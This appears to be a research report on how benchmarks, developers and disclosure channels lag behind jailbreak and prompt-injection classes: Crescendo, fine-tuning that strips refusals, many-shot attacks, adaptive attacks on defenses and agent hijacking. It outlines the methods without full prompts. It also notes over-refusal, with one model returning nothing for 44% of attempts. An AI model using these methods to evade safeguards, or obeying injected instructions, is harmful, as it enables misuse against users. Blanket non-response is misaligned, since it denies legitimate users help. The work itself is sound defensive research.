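| *PsychoPass* | 8 | 2 per conversation | A score above 0.8 out of 1 |
| Dou and Yang | 7 | 3 per turn | A score of 4 or 5 out of 5 |

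The software used to run an attack affects the result, even with the same requests and the same limit on turns. Dou and Yang ran Crescendo on 200 HarmBench requests against Llama 3.1 8B. It succeeded 87.5% of the time in PyRIT and 91.0% in their system. Although the totals were close, the outcome differed for 37 requests, with 22 succeeding only in their system and 15 only in PyRIT. A developer using such a test to find which kinds of request need more work could reach different conclusions depending on the software.

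Giving the model tools changed the results again, so chatbot results are a poor substitute for testing an agent. Crescendo's success rate in Dou and Yang's system fell from 91.0% to 78.0%, perhaps because tool calls interrupted the conversation's gradual build-up. The success rate of another multi-turn attack, which invents characters to lead toward the goal, rose from 51.0% to 56.0%.

Automatic scoring is another weak point. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* tested Crescendo against circuit breakers, a training method that disrupts a model's internal activity when it starts to produce something harmful. Automated Crescendo attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time, whereas earlier work had found an average success rate of 3.8% for a range of unfamiliar single-message attacks. The exact rate for Crescendo is uncertain because the scoring model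 sometimes disagreed with the researchers about what counted as a jailbreak. However, the researchers also carried out five attacks by hand and confirmed that they worked, which shows that circuit breakers were vulnerable to Crescendo.

### Multi-turn attacks in benchmarks and system cards

Researchers often run multi-turn attacks on requests taken from HarmBench, as Dou and Yang did, but this does not make the attacks part of the benchmark. It is unknown when a general benchmark first included an adaptive multi-turn attack. The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark still did not include such attacks in October 2026, 30 months after Crescendo appeared.

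Developers noticed the problem early. Meta's red team used multi-turn attacks on Llama 3 and concluded that longer conversations generally led to more harmful answers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a "gradually escalating violation" that closely resembles Crescendo, and warns that a model has trouble recovering once it starts giving harmful answers. But it doesn't give a success rate for these attacks.

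Some later system cards also lacked a measurement of multi-turn jailbreak success. According to VentureBeat, the security company Promptfoo tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and found that jailbreak success rose from 4.3% at baseline to 78.5% in multi-turn scenarios. OpenAI's system card for the model had no equivalent measurement.

OpenAI and Anthropic both now publish multi-turn results but produce them differently. For each of Anthropic's tests, policy experts describe a simulated user's personality, goals and tactics. Claude Opus 4.6 then plays that user and tries to steer the tested model gradually toward something harmful. Anthropic reports the share of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout.

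In September Anthropic replaced its test for online influence campaigns with one that has 16 scenarios and ten conversations for each. The new test also counts partial help as a failure, so its scores aren't comparable with the old ones. Anthropic also warns against comparing scores between subjects, because each has its own grading rules. Without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the model's results were close to those for Mythos 5 overall but worse for surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism.

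Anthropic also runs a more aggressive test for cyberattacks, in which an automated attacker can send up to 400 messages and rewind the conversation whenever an approach fails. The product's safeguards are on, and an attack counts as successful only if a program confirms that the attacker completed the task, such as encrypting a directory. Fable 5.1 was about as resistant as Fable 5 in this test.

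OpenAI tests Astra with attackers that it derived from its own red-teaming and that adjust to the model's replies. A model passes at ten attempts only if it gives no harmful help in any of them. OpenAI did not use these attackers to train Astra, which makes the improvement it reports over earlier models more convincing. The test leaves out the filters that run in the product.

According to Anthropic's card, the company also ran multi-turn tests for previous releases, so its first published figure must be older than September 2026. The reporting delay is therefore shorter than 29 months, but its exact length is unknown. Neither company reports a result for Crescendo by name in its multi-turn section.

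### Fine-tuning attacks

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. A company might use it to teach a model its customer service style, but an attacker can use it to train away refusals. Some researchers think examples in a prompt act like a short round of training. If so, fine-tuning makes the same kind of change permanent. Afterwards the attacker can ask directly for what they want, so a filter has no strange prompt to detect. The attacker needs either an open-weight model or access to a developer's fine-tuning service.

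On 5 October 2023, Xiangyu Qi, Yi Zeng and colleagues from Princeton, Virginia Tech, Stanford and IBM published *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents. The share of harmful requests it answered harmfully rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. Training on ordinary, harmless examples also weakened its refusals, though much less, so a customer could damage a model's safeguards by accident. Xianjun Yang and colleagues had posted similar results for open-weight models a day earlier.

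Benchmarks such as HarmBench and JailbreakBench send prompts to a model without changing it, so testers can't add a fine-tuning attack as just another prompt. They have to choose the training examples, decide how long to train, and repeat the work for every model. They also have to check that the model is still competent afterwards, because a model that complies with every request is not very dangerous if it has lost the knowledge needed to answer, such as chemistry. There is no clear date for when a general benchmark first included fine-tuning attacks.

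The attack matters most for open-weight models because a developer cannot take back a model that people have downloaded. Llama 3.1 came out nine months after Qi's paper. To test whether it would help someone plan a chemical or biological attack, Meta gave pairs of participants six hours to write a fictitious plan, some with only the internet and some with Llama 3 as well. The model did not make a significant difference. Meta says it gave the model web search and tools for running code, but does not mention training away its refusals first. The result is therefore much less reassuring about a version retrained by an attacker than about the model as released.

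As a partial substitute, developers of closed models can test a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse. Anthropic did this in September 2026 when it measured how well Mythos 5.1 could run an influence campaign. Such a test measures what the model can do without refusals, but not how many examples or how much money an outsider would need to remove them.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

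OpenAI appears to have been the first developer to publish figures on a deliberate fine-tuning attack against its own release. On 5 August 2025 it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. The same day, Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI published *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, and the gpt-oss system card reported results from the study. These figures came out 22 months after Qi's paper.

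Wallace and colleagues assumed that an attacker could remove the model's refusals, and asked how dangerous the model could then become. They used a procedure they called malicious fine-tuning, which trained the model to comply with harmful requests and to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, it practiced tasks related to creating threats, with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, it practiced hacking challenges in a coding environment.

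The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. The retrained model may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance what was already available. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to release the model.

This is a much more demanding test than Qi's. An attacker can remove refusals for 20 cents, while OpenAI's study assumed one with the skills and computing power to teach the model new abilities. It is more useful for deciding whether to publish a model's weights, since the developer should expect someone to remove the refusals. But the result depends on the training methods OpenAI had in 2025, and people can apply better ones to the same downloaded model for years. The comparison with other open models can also miss a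 gradual rise in overall risk, because each model can pass if it is only slightly more capable than the last.

A company that wants to fine-tune a model for its own customers needs to know how much of the model's resistance survives ordinary training. A study of the worst possible attacker does not measure this, but Qi and colleagues had already done so in 2023.

### The delays so far

The table's start date is 2 April 2024 for both many-shot jailbreaking and multi-turn attacks, and 5 October 2023 for fine-tuning attacks. The starting point for multi-turn attacks is Crescendo.

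| | Many-shot jailbreaking | Multi-turn attacks | Fine-tuning attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published by | Anthropic | Microsoft researchers | University and IBM researchers |
| What a test needs | One very long prompt | An attacker that reacts to the model | A training run for each model |
| Public dataset of attacks | Unknown | 5 months or less (August 2024) | Unknown |
| First independent benchmark | Unknown; 7 months if LongSafetyBench counts | Unknown; missing from MLCommons after 30 months | Unknown |
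| First figure from a developer | Under 4 months (Meta, July 2024) | Unknown; under 29 months | 22 months (OpenAI, August 2025) |
| Separate results in OpenAI's and Anthropic's September 2026 cards | None in the jailbreak sections | Yes, in both | Unknown |

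## How defenses follow, from blocking one prompt to resisting a class

A developer who learns of a new attack can block the particular prompt, train a detector on examples of the attack, or change the model or the surrounding system so that the attack's mechanism stops working. The faster responses usually stop a narrower range of attacks.

| Response | What the developer changes | Rough time needed | What it stops |
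|---|---|---|---|
| Block a known prompt | A filter rule or the model's standing instructions | Days or less | That prompt and close copies |
| Retrain a detector | A separate model that screens messages | Days to weeks | New prompts that resemble the examples |
| Change the model or system | The model's training, or what it can do | Months or longer | Ideally, the whole class |

### How each response works

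Blocking an attack can be as simple as rejecting messages that contain a certain phrase. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) recall that some early developers added "browsing: disable" to a model's instructions, and attackers soon learned to write "browsing: enable". Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) adapted most of the published attacks they used in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the safety organization FAR.AI, because they expected companies to have blocked the exact wording but not the idea behind it.

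A detector reads each message and estimates how likely it is to be an attack. The developer sets a threshold and blocks everything that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless messages. Even a detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages blocks 1,000 of every million harmless messages.

A change to the system can stop a whole class of attacks if it doesn't depend on recognizing the attack. For example, a filter that reads the model's answers can catch weapons instructions however the user obtained them. An attacker may respond by asking for the answer in code, so Timm and colleagues recommend also monitoring the model's reasoning and internal activity. Developers can also limit the damage a successful attack on an agent can do. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a browser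 agent that asks customers to confirm certain actions, such as purchases, and can work without being logged in to their accounts. While the agent is logged out, an injection that fools it can't make it send money from those accounts.

Retraining the main model doesn't always stop the mechanism behind an attack. After Anil and colleagues trained models against many-shot jailbreaking, attackers could still succeed by using more examples. Layered protections also take time to develop. According to Timm and colleagues, the strongest safeguards they tested appear to have taken more than a year of repeated improvement, starting with systems that Anthropic and OpenAI deployed in May and July 2025.

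### How quickly a detector goes out of date

Retraining a large model is slow and expensive, so its safety training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a detector that a developer can update weekly would keep up better.

Piet and colleagues' dataset covers February to December 2023 and contains about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests, all dated. The harmless requests come from real conversations with a chatbot, but the researchers simulated about 3,000 of the jailbreaks using 76 templates from a website where people shared and voted on jailbreaks. For each day, they drew ten templates at random, favoring popular or quickly rising ones, and added a harmful request to each. Nearly all the other jailbreaks came from forums and prompt-sharing sites.

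Piet and colleagues trained one detector on the first month of data and then left it unchanged. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of harmless requests, it missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% in the last month. Another detector labeled each week's messages as attacks or harmless, and the researchers added these labels to its training data without checking them and retrained it every week.

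| Detector | Jailbreaks missed after the first month |
|---|---|
| Never retrained | 4.2% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 0.3% |

The detector's own labels were as useful as human ones for retraining it, which would make weekly updates very cheap. This worked only because the detector was already accurate. When Piet and colleagues started with one week of human labels instead of a month, the self-trained detector caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at a looser threshold, slightly fewer than the 98.0% caught by a detector that was never retrained.

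The data also favored this method. The 3,000 prompts came from 76 templates, so the detector had about 40 examples of each template, on average, to learn from. Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector or try to evade it. They left out multi-turn attacks and automatically optimized ones, such as those made with GCG.

The detector did poorly on two kinds of automated attack that were missing from its training data. It caught 14% of the GCG prompts that had drawn harmful answers and 10% of such prompts from AutoDAN. Weekly retraining had kept the detector up to date with human-written jailbreaks but had done little to prepare it for a new class of attack.

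To detect new classes of attack, Piet and colleagues built a monitor that identifies attacks by their effect. When the model gives a harmful answer, the monitor replaces the harmful request in the prompt with each of ten others. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, it classifies the rest of the prompt as a reusable jailbreak. The monitor caught 79% of the successful GCG prompts and 51% of the AutoDAN ones, and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless requests. It can't prevent an attack's first success, but it can find examples that a developer can use to retrain the detector.

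### Learning from one example

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much protection a developer can get from a single example of an attack. They used six kinds of jailbreak, including many-shot jailbreaking and the multi-turn attack Crescendo. For each kind, they showed a language model one successful prompt and had it try to write 1,000 imitations aimed at other harmful requests. They then used the imitations to build five defenses.

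The best defense was a retrained detector. It reduced the attacks' success rate by 99.6% on new prompts of the same kinds, and by 93.6% on variants it wasn't trained on. These variants included a many-shot attack with more examples and a Crescendo attack with its messages in code. Much of the improvement came from training on the imitations. Across both tests, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time when the detector was trained on the original examples alone, and 1.3% of the time with the full set of imitations.

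Another defense, closer to blocking known prompts, used text-matching rules written by a language model. The rules worked well on new prompts of the same kinds but much less well on the variants.

These results are encouraging for a developer that has just discovered an attack, but all the variants belonged to classes that the detector had already seen. Peng and colleagues also warn that attackers who know how the system works might design attacks to exploit it.

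The method also requires someone to notice the attack first. Peng and colleagues assume that a developer can identify harmful answers after sending them. Relying on this may be acceptable if each answer does little damage, but much less so if one answer could help someone build a weapon. They suggest that developers encourage outsiders to report attacks privately, including through bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws), and cite Anthropic's 2024 program as an example.

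### From report to patch

Few companies publish how long they take to fix an attack. The available cases range from one business day to more than a month.

The fastest case involved ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can browse and act for a customer. OpenAI reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation combined ordinary software flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent. The combination worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. But because the attack needed several steps, OpenAI could have stopped it by repairing a software flaw, without making the model harder to hijack.

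The security company Aurascape says it reported another ChatGPT vulnerability on 4 August 2025. According to its press release, OpenAI confirmed the problem that day and patched it within two weeks.

*New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (SC Media, 2026) describes an indirect prompt injection that hid its instructions in encrypted text and got xAI's Grok to leak a user's private data. Someone reported the flaw to xAI in June 2026, but the attack still worked in August.

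Developers can also defend against attacks before anyone outside the testing team sees them. VentureBeat reports that 16 researchers with relevant biology training submitted 110 attacks on ChatGPT Agent before its launch. Sixteen of the attacks exceeded OpenAI's risk thresholds, and the company used the findings to make fixes before release.

OpenAI has tried to make such testing continuous for Atlas, its browser agent. The company trained a model to search for prompt injections by trial and error, with access to the agent's private reasoning, which outside attackers can't see. In one test, this automated attacker planted an email that made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's boss instead of writing an out-of-office reply. After the attacker found a new class of injections, OpenAI retrained the agent, strengthened other safeguards and sent the update to all Atlas users in December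 2025.

OpenAI did not say how long that cycle took or how much the attacks' success rate fell. The other public accounts of patches also lack a success rate for similar attacks after the fix, so they show how quickly a company can fix a reported vulnerability but not whether the whole class of attacks has become less effective.

### More training examples, or more kinds of attack

If OpenAI's automated attacker keeps finding the same trick, the agent may learn little from the extra examples. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues), published in November 2026, provides evidence of this problem.

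He and colleagues ran two existing attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on small models performing 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, one of the models, PISmith hijacked 69% of the tasks at least once and RL-Hammer hijacked 33%. They collected every injection that worked and trained the models on each tool's collection in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, which rewarded a model for finishing the user's task without obeying the injection. The other taught the model to copy recorded examples of good behavior. They then attacked each trained model on 40 new tasks with three unfamiliar methods and counted the tasks hijacked by the most successful one.

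| Model and training | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, examples collected | 4,282 | 7,132 |
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 hijacked | 19 of 40 hijacked |
| Qwen3-4B, copying good behavior | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, examples collected | 1,671 | 1,783 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, copying good behavior | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

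The model trained on the larger collection was easier to hijack in three of the four comparisons, but only one gap was large. The others were differences of one or two tasks, and the two collections for Llama-8B were almost the same size. Zorz (2026) adds in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how often an agent would fail on ordinary tasks.

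The large gap may also exist because the Qwen model that resisted better gives up more often on any task, and so carries out fewer of an attacker's commands. Without any attack, it completed 55% of ordinary tasks, compared with 61% for the one trained on PISmith's larger collection. Training can greatly reduce task completion. Llama-8B finished 40% of ordinary tasks before training, but only 15% after learning to copy good behavior on RL-Hammer's attacks.

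The experiment compares two tools, so it doesn't isolate the effect of adding examples. *AutoPI* (2026) cites a more direct test, in which researchers added automatically generated attacks to an agent's training. Most of these attacks followed two templates. After the training, an unfamiliar family of attacks succeeded 30.7% of the time, up from 25.7%.

He and colleagues suggest that attack tools get stuck because they earn the same reward for repeating a trick as for finding a new one. Both tools encourage variety but measure it by wording, which an attacker can change without changing the trick. The researchers' own tool, PIPETTE, sorts successful injections by how they redirect the agent and gives extra reward for methods it hasn't found before.

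Attackers hijacked models trained with PIPETTE on at most 4 of the 40 tasks, even when they could revise an injection about 250 times. The Qwen model also completed slightly more ordinary tasks than it had before training. PIPETTE changes the defensive training as well as the attacks, so the greater variety of attacks may account for only part of the improvement. Still, a developer that reports training on thousands of attacks should also report how many different methods those attacks use.

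### Attacks designed to beat a defense

Researchers often test a new defense against a fixed set of published attacks. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, a group including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defenses against attackers that could adapt to them. Some defenses added warnings to the prompt, and others trained the model on known attacks, screened messages with a detector, or used hidden checks to reveal an injection.

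The attackers proposed an attack, observed the result, kept what worked best and tried again. Some versions used automated methods, including reinforcement learning and a search that repeatedly modified promising prompts. More than 500 people also took part in a public competition.

Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Against one defense, which trained a model on known prompt injections, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and the adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. In scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them.

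Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers plenty of computing power and, in some tests, let them see how confident a detector was. Their results show that the defenses can be broken, but not how much a typical criminal would have to spend. They also tested most defenses individually, whereas a commercial product may combine several. They consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers, but adding more detectors did not stop the adaptive attacks.

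A low success rate on old prompts is therefore weak evidence that the defense delay for a class has ended.

### Old attacks on new models

Well-known attacks can keep working after years of testing. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests. All three models faced two families of attack that had been in HarmBench since February 2024.

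In Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), first published in 2023, one language model writes several versions of a prompt, reads the target model's replies and develops the most promising versions further. In Persuasive Adversarial Prompts (PAP), from 2024, a language model rewrites a request once using human persuasion techniques, without adjusting to the target's reply.

Franco used five judge models from different companies and counted an attack as successful only if at least four rated the answer harmful.

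| | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 5.02% | 8.52% | 8.75% |
| PAP | 0.42% | 3.00% | 7.63% |
| Both families combined | 2.72% | 5.76% | 8.19% |
| TAP, counting only attempts that got a reply | 9.74% | 10.13% | 12.07% |
| PAP, counting only attempts that got a reply | 0.69% | 3.07% | 9.50% |

Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, had the highest combined rate. The increase from Fable 5 came mostly from persuasion, which worked about 18 times as often on the newer model. The difference under TAP was smaller, and much of it came from how often the models replied. Fable 5 returned no text for 44% of all attempts, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1. Returning no text stops an attack, but it may also frustrate people with legitimate requests.

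An important weakness of the comparison between the two Fable models is that Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, and that attacker may have written better prompts. He argues that a stronger attacker should have raised success rates across the board, yet TAP attacks on child safety succeeded less often against Fable 5.1 than against Fable 5. That is reasonable evidence, but better prompt writing could matter more for persuasion, where the attacker gets only one try. Franco has not run the newer attacker against Fable 5, which would settle the question.

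The ranking of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 also depends on how many of the five judges had to agree. Fable 5.1 did worse when the threshold was three or more, and Opus 4.8 did worse when it was one or two. Fable 5 did best at every threshold. Franco tested the models through an API, without the extra filters and monitoring a finished product might have, so the rates could be lower in practice.

Some older methods are less useful than others. Fixed disguises, such as encoding a request or splitting it into pieces, worked 0.17% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5. Franco did not test them on Fable 5.1.

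Persuasion had become much less effective by Fable 5. If the result for Fable 5.1 is correct, some of that protection then disappeared. A single defense date can't show this reversal, so developers would need to repeat the same test on each release.

### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

In FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, published in 2026, Timm and colleagues propose the least protection that a leading model should have. The model should resist a set of widely available jailbreak techniques when users seek help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. They reason that some companies already block these attacks with publicly described methods, so others could do the same.

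The set contains 67 techniques. Some carry the harmful request, while others add a persona, change the text's format or ask a prepared follow-up question. There are more than 100 million ways to combine them. Timm and colleagues tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer. They called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in any one of five subject areas.

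To save money, they first tried each combination on eight requests per area and dropped those that failed on more than half. They then tried the rest on 24 new requests and used the full set only for those that worked on at least half. The main results come from tests in June and July 2026.

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
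| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert choices | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost of finding one at random | About $58 | About $278 | Minimum only | Minimum only |

More than three-quarters of the expert's combinations worked on Grok 4.5. Ten of the combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology on the earlier Grok 4.3, but none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, the newer model did no better overall.

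The dollar figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software and searches at random. They are useful for comparing models, but someone starting from nothing could spend much more, and an expert might spend less. For the two models with no universal jailbreaks, Timm and colleagues could calculate only a minimum cost. Including those minimums, they estimate that the cost of breaking the models varies more than a hundredfold.

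A model that passes could still be vulnerable to some of the 100 million combinations. Zero successes in 1,000 random trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%, or 300,000 working combinations. That is an upper limit, not an estimate, and the expert's 500 failures make a high number less likely.

The scoring system could also have missed some jailbreaks. In a sample, it missed 23.6% of the successful answers that human reviewers identified. If that rate held everywhere, a combination that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% on average, too low to count as universal.

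The standard excludes attacks that repeatedly adjust to the model's replies, because running them on so many requests would cost too much. This leaves out TAP, the more successful of Franco's two attack families, as well as the adaptive methods that Nasr and colleagues used. The tests also covered only direct conversations with a model, not agents or indirect prompt injection.

A model can resist universal jailbreaks, which are fixed methods that work on most requests in a subject, and still fail on many individual requests. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for Opus 4.8 in its tests, including in cybersecurity. But Franco's attackers, who wrote a new prompt for each request, succeeded on 26.7% of attempts involving phishing and ransomware.

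A pass also applies only to the model version tested. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 but not Fable 5.1, and Franco found persuasion far more effective on Fable 5.1. Timm and colleagues plan to update the leaderboard with each major release and to revise the standard as new attacks appear.

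## Why some attack classes are taken up sooner than others

Benchmark makers have mostly been quickest to adopt attacks that a tester can run cheaply and score automatically. Developers, by contrast, tend to publish their own figures on an attack when they launch a product it could harm or have a defense to report. There are at least six plausible explanations for the differences between attack classes, and each fits only some of the histories.

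### Products that expose the weakness

A developer has a reason to test for an attack once it sells a product the attack can damage. Indirect prompt injection fits this explanation well, since OpenAI and Anthropic published their first figures on it when they released agents that could click and type. Preamble, the company that first reported prompt injection to OpenAI, writes in *5 Years of Defending AI* that the attack was not a critical threat to customers in 2022 because language models were not connected to outside systems.

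Bing Chat was reading web pages for its users from February 2023, but no developer published figures on indirect injection for well over a year. This may be because a chatbot that only answers is less dangerous than an agent that sends email, but tool poisoning counts against that explanation. Agents that use outside tools can read private files and pass them on, yet OpenAI's card of September 2026 still had no separate figure for tool poisoning. OpenAI was also already selling its fine-tuning service when Qi and colleagues attacked it in 2023, but it first published figures on such an attack nearly two years later, for models that anyone could download.

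Many-shot jailbreaking is harder to classify. It has the shortest known reporting delay of any class, even though the access it requires would predict slow reporting. Anil and colleagues noted that its basic form needs API access, because ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not let users insert an invented dialogue history. Meta reported it, and anyone can download Meta's models. A person running a downloaded model controls everything in its prompt, so Meta's models were more exposed than a consumer chatbot.

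### Cost of running and scoring the attack

If attacks that are easier to test are taken up sooner, single fixed prompts should enter benchmarks before attacks that need a conversation or a training run. Benchmarks fit this pattern fairly well. Tool poisoning and GCG reached them within months, while MLCommons still leaves out multi-turn attacks. Many-shot jailbreaking is the main exception. It takes one prompt, which a tester can largely reuse, yet the earliest test that might count as a benchmark for it is a multiple-choice test that doesn't really measure it.

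Cost explains much less about what developers report. Zou and colleagues' GCG attack ran automatically from the start, but no developer's report from 2024 gives a clear separate success rate for it. OpenAI paid for a study of malicious fine-tuning that was far more expensive than any single-prompt test. A company that can afford to train a leading model can also afford expensive attacks on it, but most university groups cannot.

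Testing also takes longer as safeguards improve. The two models Davies compared came out six months apart, and breaking the newer one took his team at least 42 times as long. Test material can be expensive too. Chris Canal, who runs the model evaluation company EquiStamp, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) that someone had asked his company for a harder cybersecurity benchmark built on unpublished software flaws. To do that responsibly, he would have to buy the flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, so twenty test cases would cost $1 million to $2 million. That benchmark would measure hacking ability rather than resistance to attack, but a realistic test of cyber safeguards could need similar material.

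### Who found the attack

A company that discovers an attack can test for it before anyone else has heard of it. For example, Anthropic already had mitigations in place when it announced many-shot jailbreaking. In the announcement, Anil and colleagues said they wanted open sharing of such exploits to become normal among developers.

Discovery by a developer may speed up the defense against an attack without speeding up public measurement. Meta published the first known figure for many-shot jailbreaking, and the jailbreak section of Anthropic's own September 2026 card has no separate result for it. Microsoft researchers developed Crescendo, yet multi-turn attacks have been among the slowest to enter benchmarks. Tool poisoning, which an outside security company disclosed, was among the quickest.

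When an outsider finds an attack, much depends on whether the news reaches someone who can act on it.

### How reports reach developers, and where they get lost

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined how 264 AI companies accept reports of security flaws. It found that 36% had no public reporting channel and only 18% mentioned problems specific to AI. The companies that mentioned such problems treated the two main kinds of attack very differently.

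| | Companies that accept reports | Companies that exclude them |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |

Google said it excluded jailbreaks because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and a complete fix may be infeasible. OpenAI wrote in its policy that it can't directly fix problems with the model itself. By contrast, a prompt injection that leaks a customer's data looks like an ordinary security flaw with an identifiable victim. That difference could help explain why Anthropic and OpenAI publish so much on prompt injection. The numbers are small, though, and Piao and colleagues point out that a company may accept AI flaws under general rules that don't mention them.

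Barton-Cooper, who has found several universal jailbreaks, and Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026) that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete way to report jailbreaks. To report a weapons-related jailbreak, a researcher must be accepted into a bounty program and sign a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement bars researchers from disclosing even jailbreaks it has already fixed, unless it consents. The developer also grades the report against criteria the researcher can't see.

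Outside those programs, developers may not act on a report. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University also warned several developers about another universal jailbreak. According to Futurism, some companies didn't respond and others said jailbreaks were outside their bounty programs. The technique still worked on multiple leading models months after someone first posted it on Reddit, according to TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Jailbreaking Security Threat is ‘Immediate, Tangible, and Deeply Concerning’*.

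Prompt injection reports can get lost as well. *OpenAI API Logs*, by the security company PromptArmor, describes a flaw that let planted text leak private data when a developer opened OpenAI's record of a conversation. PromptArmor reported it on 17 November 2025 and answered several rounds of questions. Bugcrowd, a firm that screens submissions, closed the report as "not applicable" on 4 December. OpenAI reopened it on 22 January 2026, after PromptArmor published the details. According to PromptArmor, OpenAI had never seen the original report.

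An attack that works on one company's model often works on others, but a researcher usually has to notify each company separately. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate that notifying a dozen organizations could take a day or more of form-filling. Their tool, FLARE-AI, prepares a single report for all affected organizations, though the July 2026 demonstration could deliver reports to only a few. One recipient is CERT/CC, which has coordinated fixes for software flaws since 1988. Its experts will review the reports and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

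Large developers also share information about attacks privately. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses, including jailbreaks. The forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and planned to try sharing with companies outside the group. It gives no figures on how many attacks they exchanged or how quickly anyone fixed them. If the sharing works well, uptake should depend less on which member discovers an attack.

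### Outside pressure

One case suggests that government intervention, which the six explanations leave out, can also speed up a defense. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Amazon researchers bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities, and the US government responded by ordering export controls on 12 June. Anthropic suspended the model for all users, trained a new classifier, and restored access on 1 July, 19 days after the order. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests.

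Anthropic says several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, the speed of the fix depended more on the government's reaction than on the danger of the attack. Anthropic then opened a program for anyone to report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 without a nondisclosure agreement, but kept its program for weapons-related jailbreaks closed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure rather than severity. That is plausible, but a company might also have good reason to control findings about biological weapons more strictly.

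Publicity can have a similar effect. Anthropic's proposed severity scale for cyber jailbreaks includes a score for how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. This score is highest for an attack that is already public and zero for one that a trusted researcher has kept confidential. Publishing an attack can therefore move it up a developer's list of priorities, which gives a frustrated researcher a reason to publish.

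### A defense to report

When developers first publish figures on an attack, they often include evidence of improvement. In their first results on indirect injection, OpenAI and Anthropic both showed how much their protections helped, and Meta reported on many-shot jailbreaking after training its models against it. More recently, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks better than its predecessor, including over longer interactions, and credited new training techniques.

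Invitations to outside testers can follow the same pattern. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* asked researchers to look for universal jailbreaks in classifiers that the company had built but not yet deployed.

Perhaps developers tend to publish when they have good news of any kind, even without a defense to report. OpenAI's fine-tuning study had no defense, but its result was reassuring. Meta's 2026 report on Muse Spark is a clear exception, since Meta's model came last in the report's comparison. OpenAI also published an unfavorable result, GPT-5.5's decline on prompt injection through connectors.

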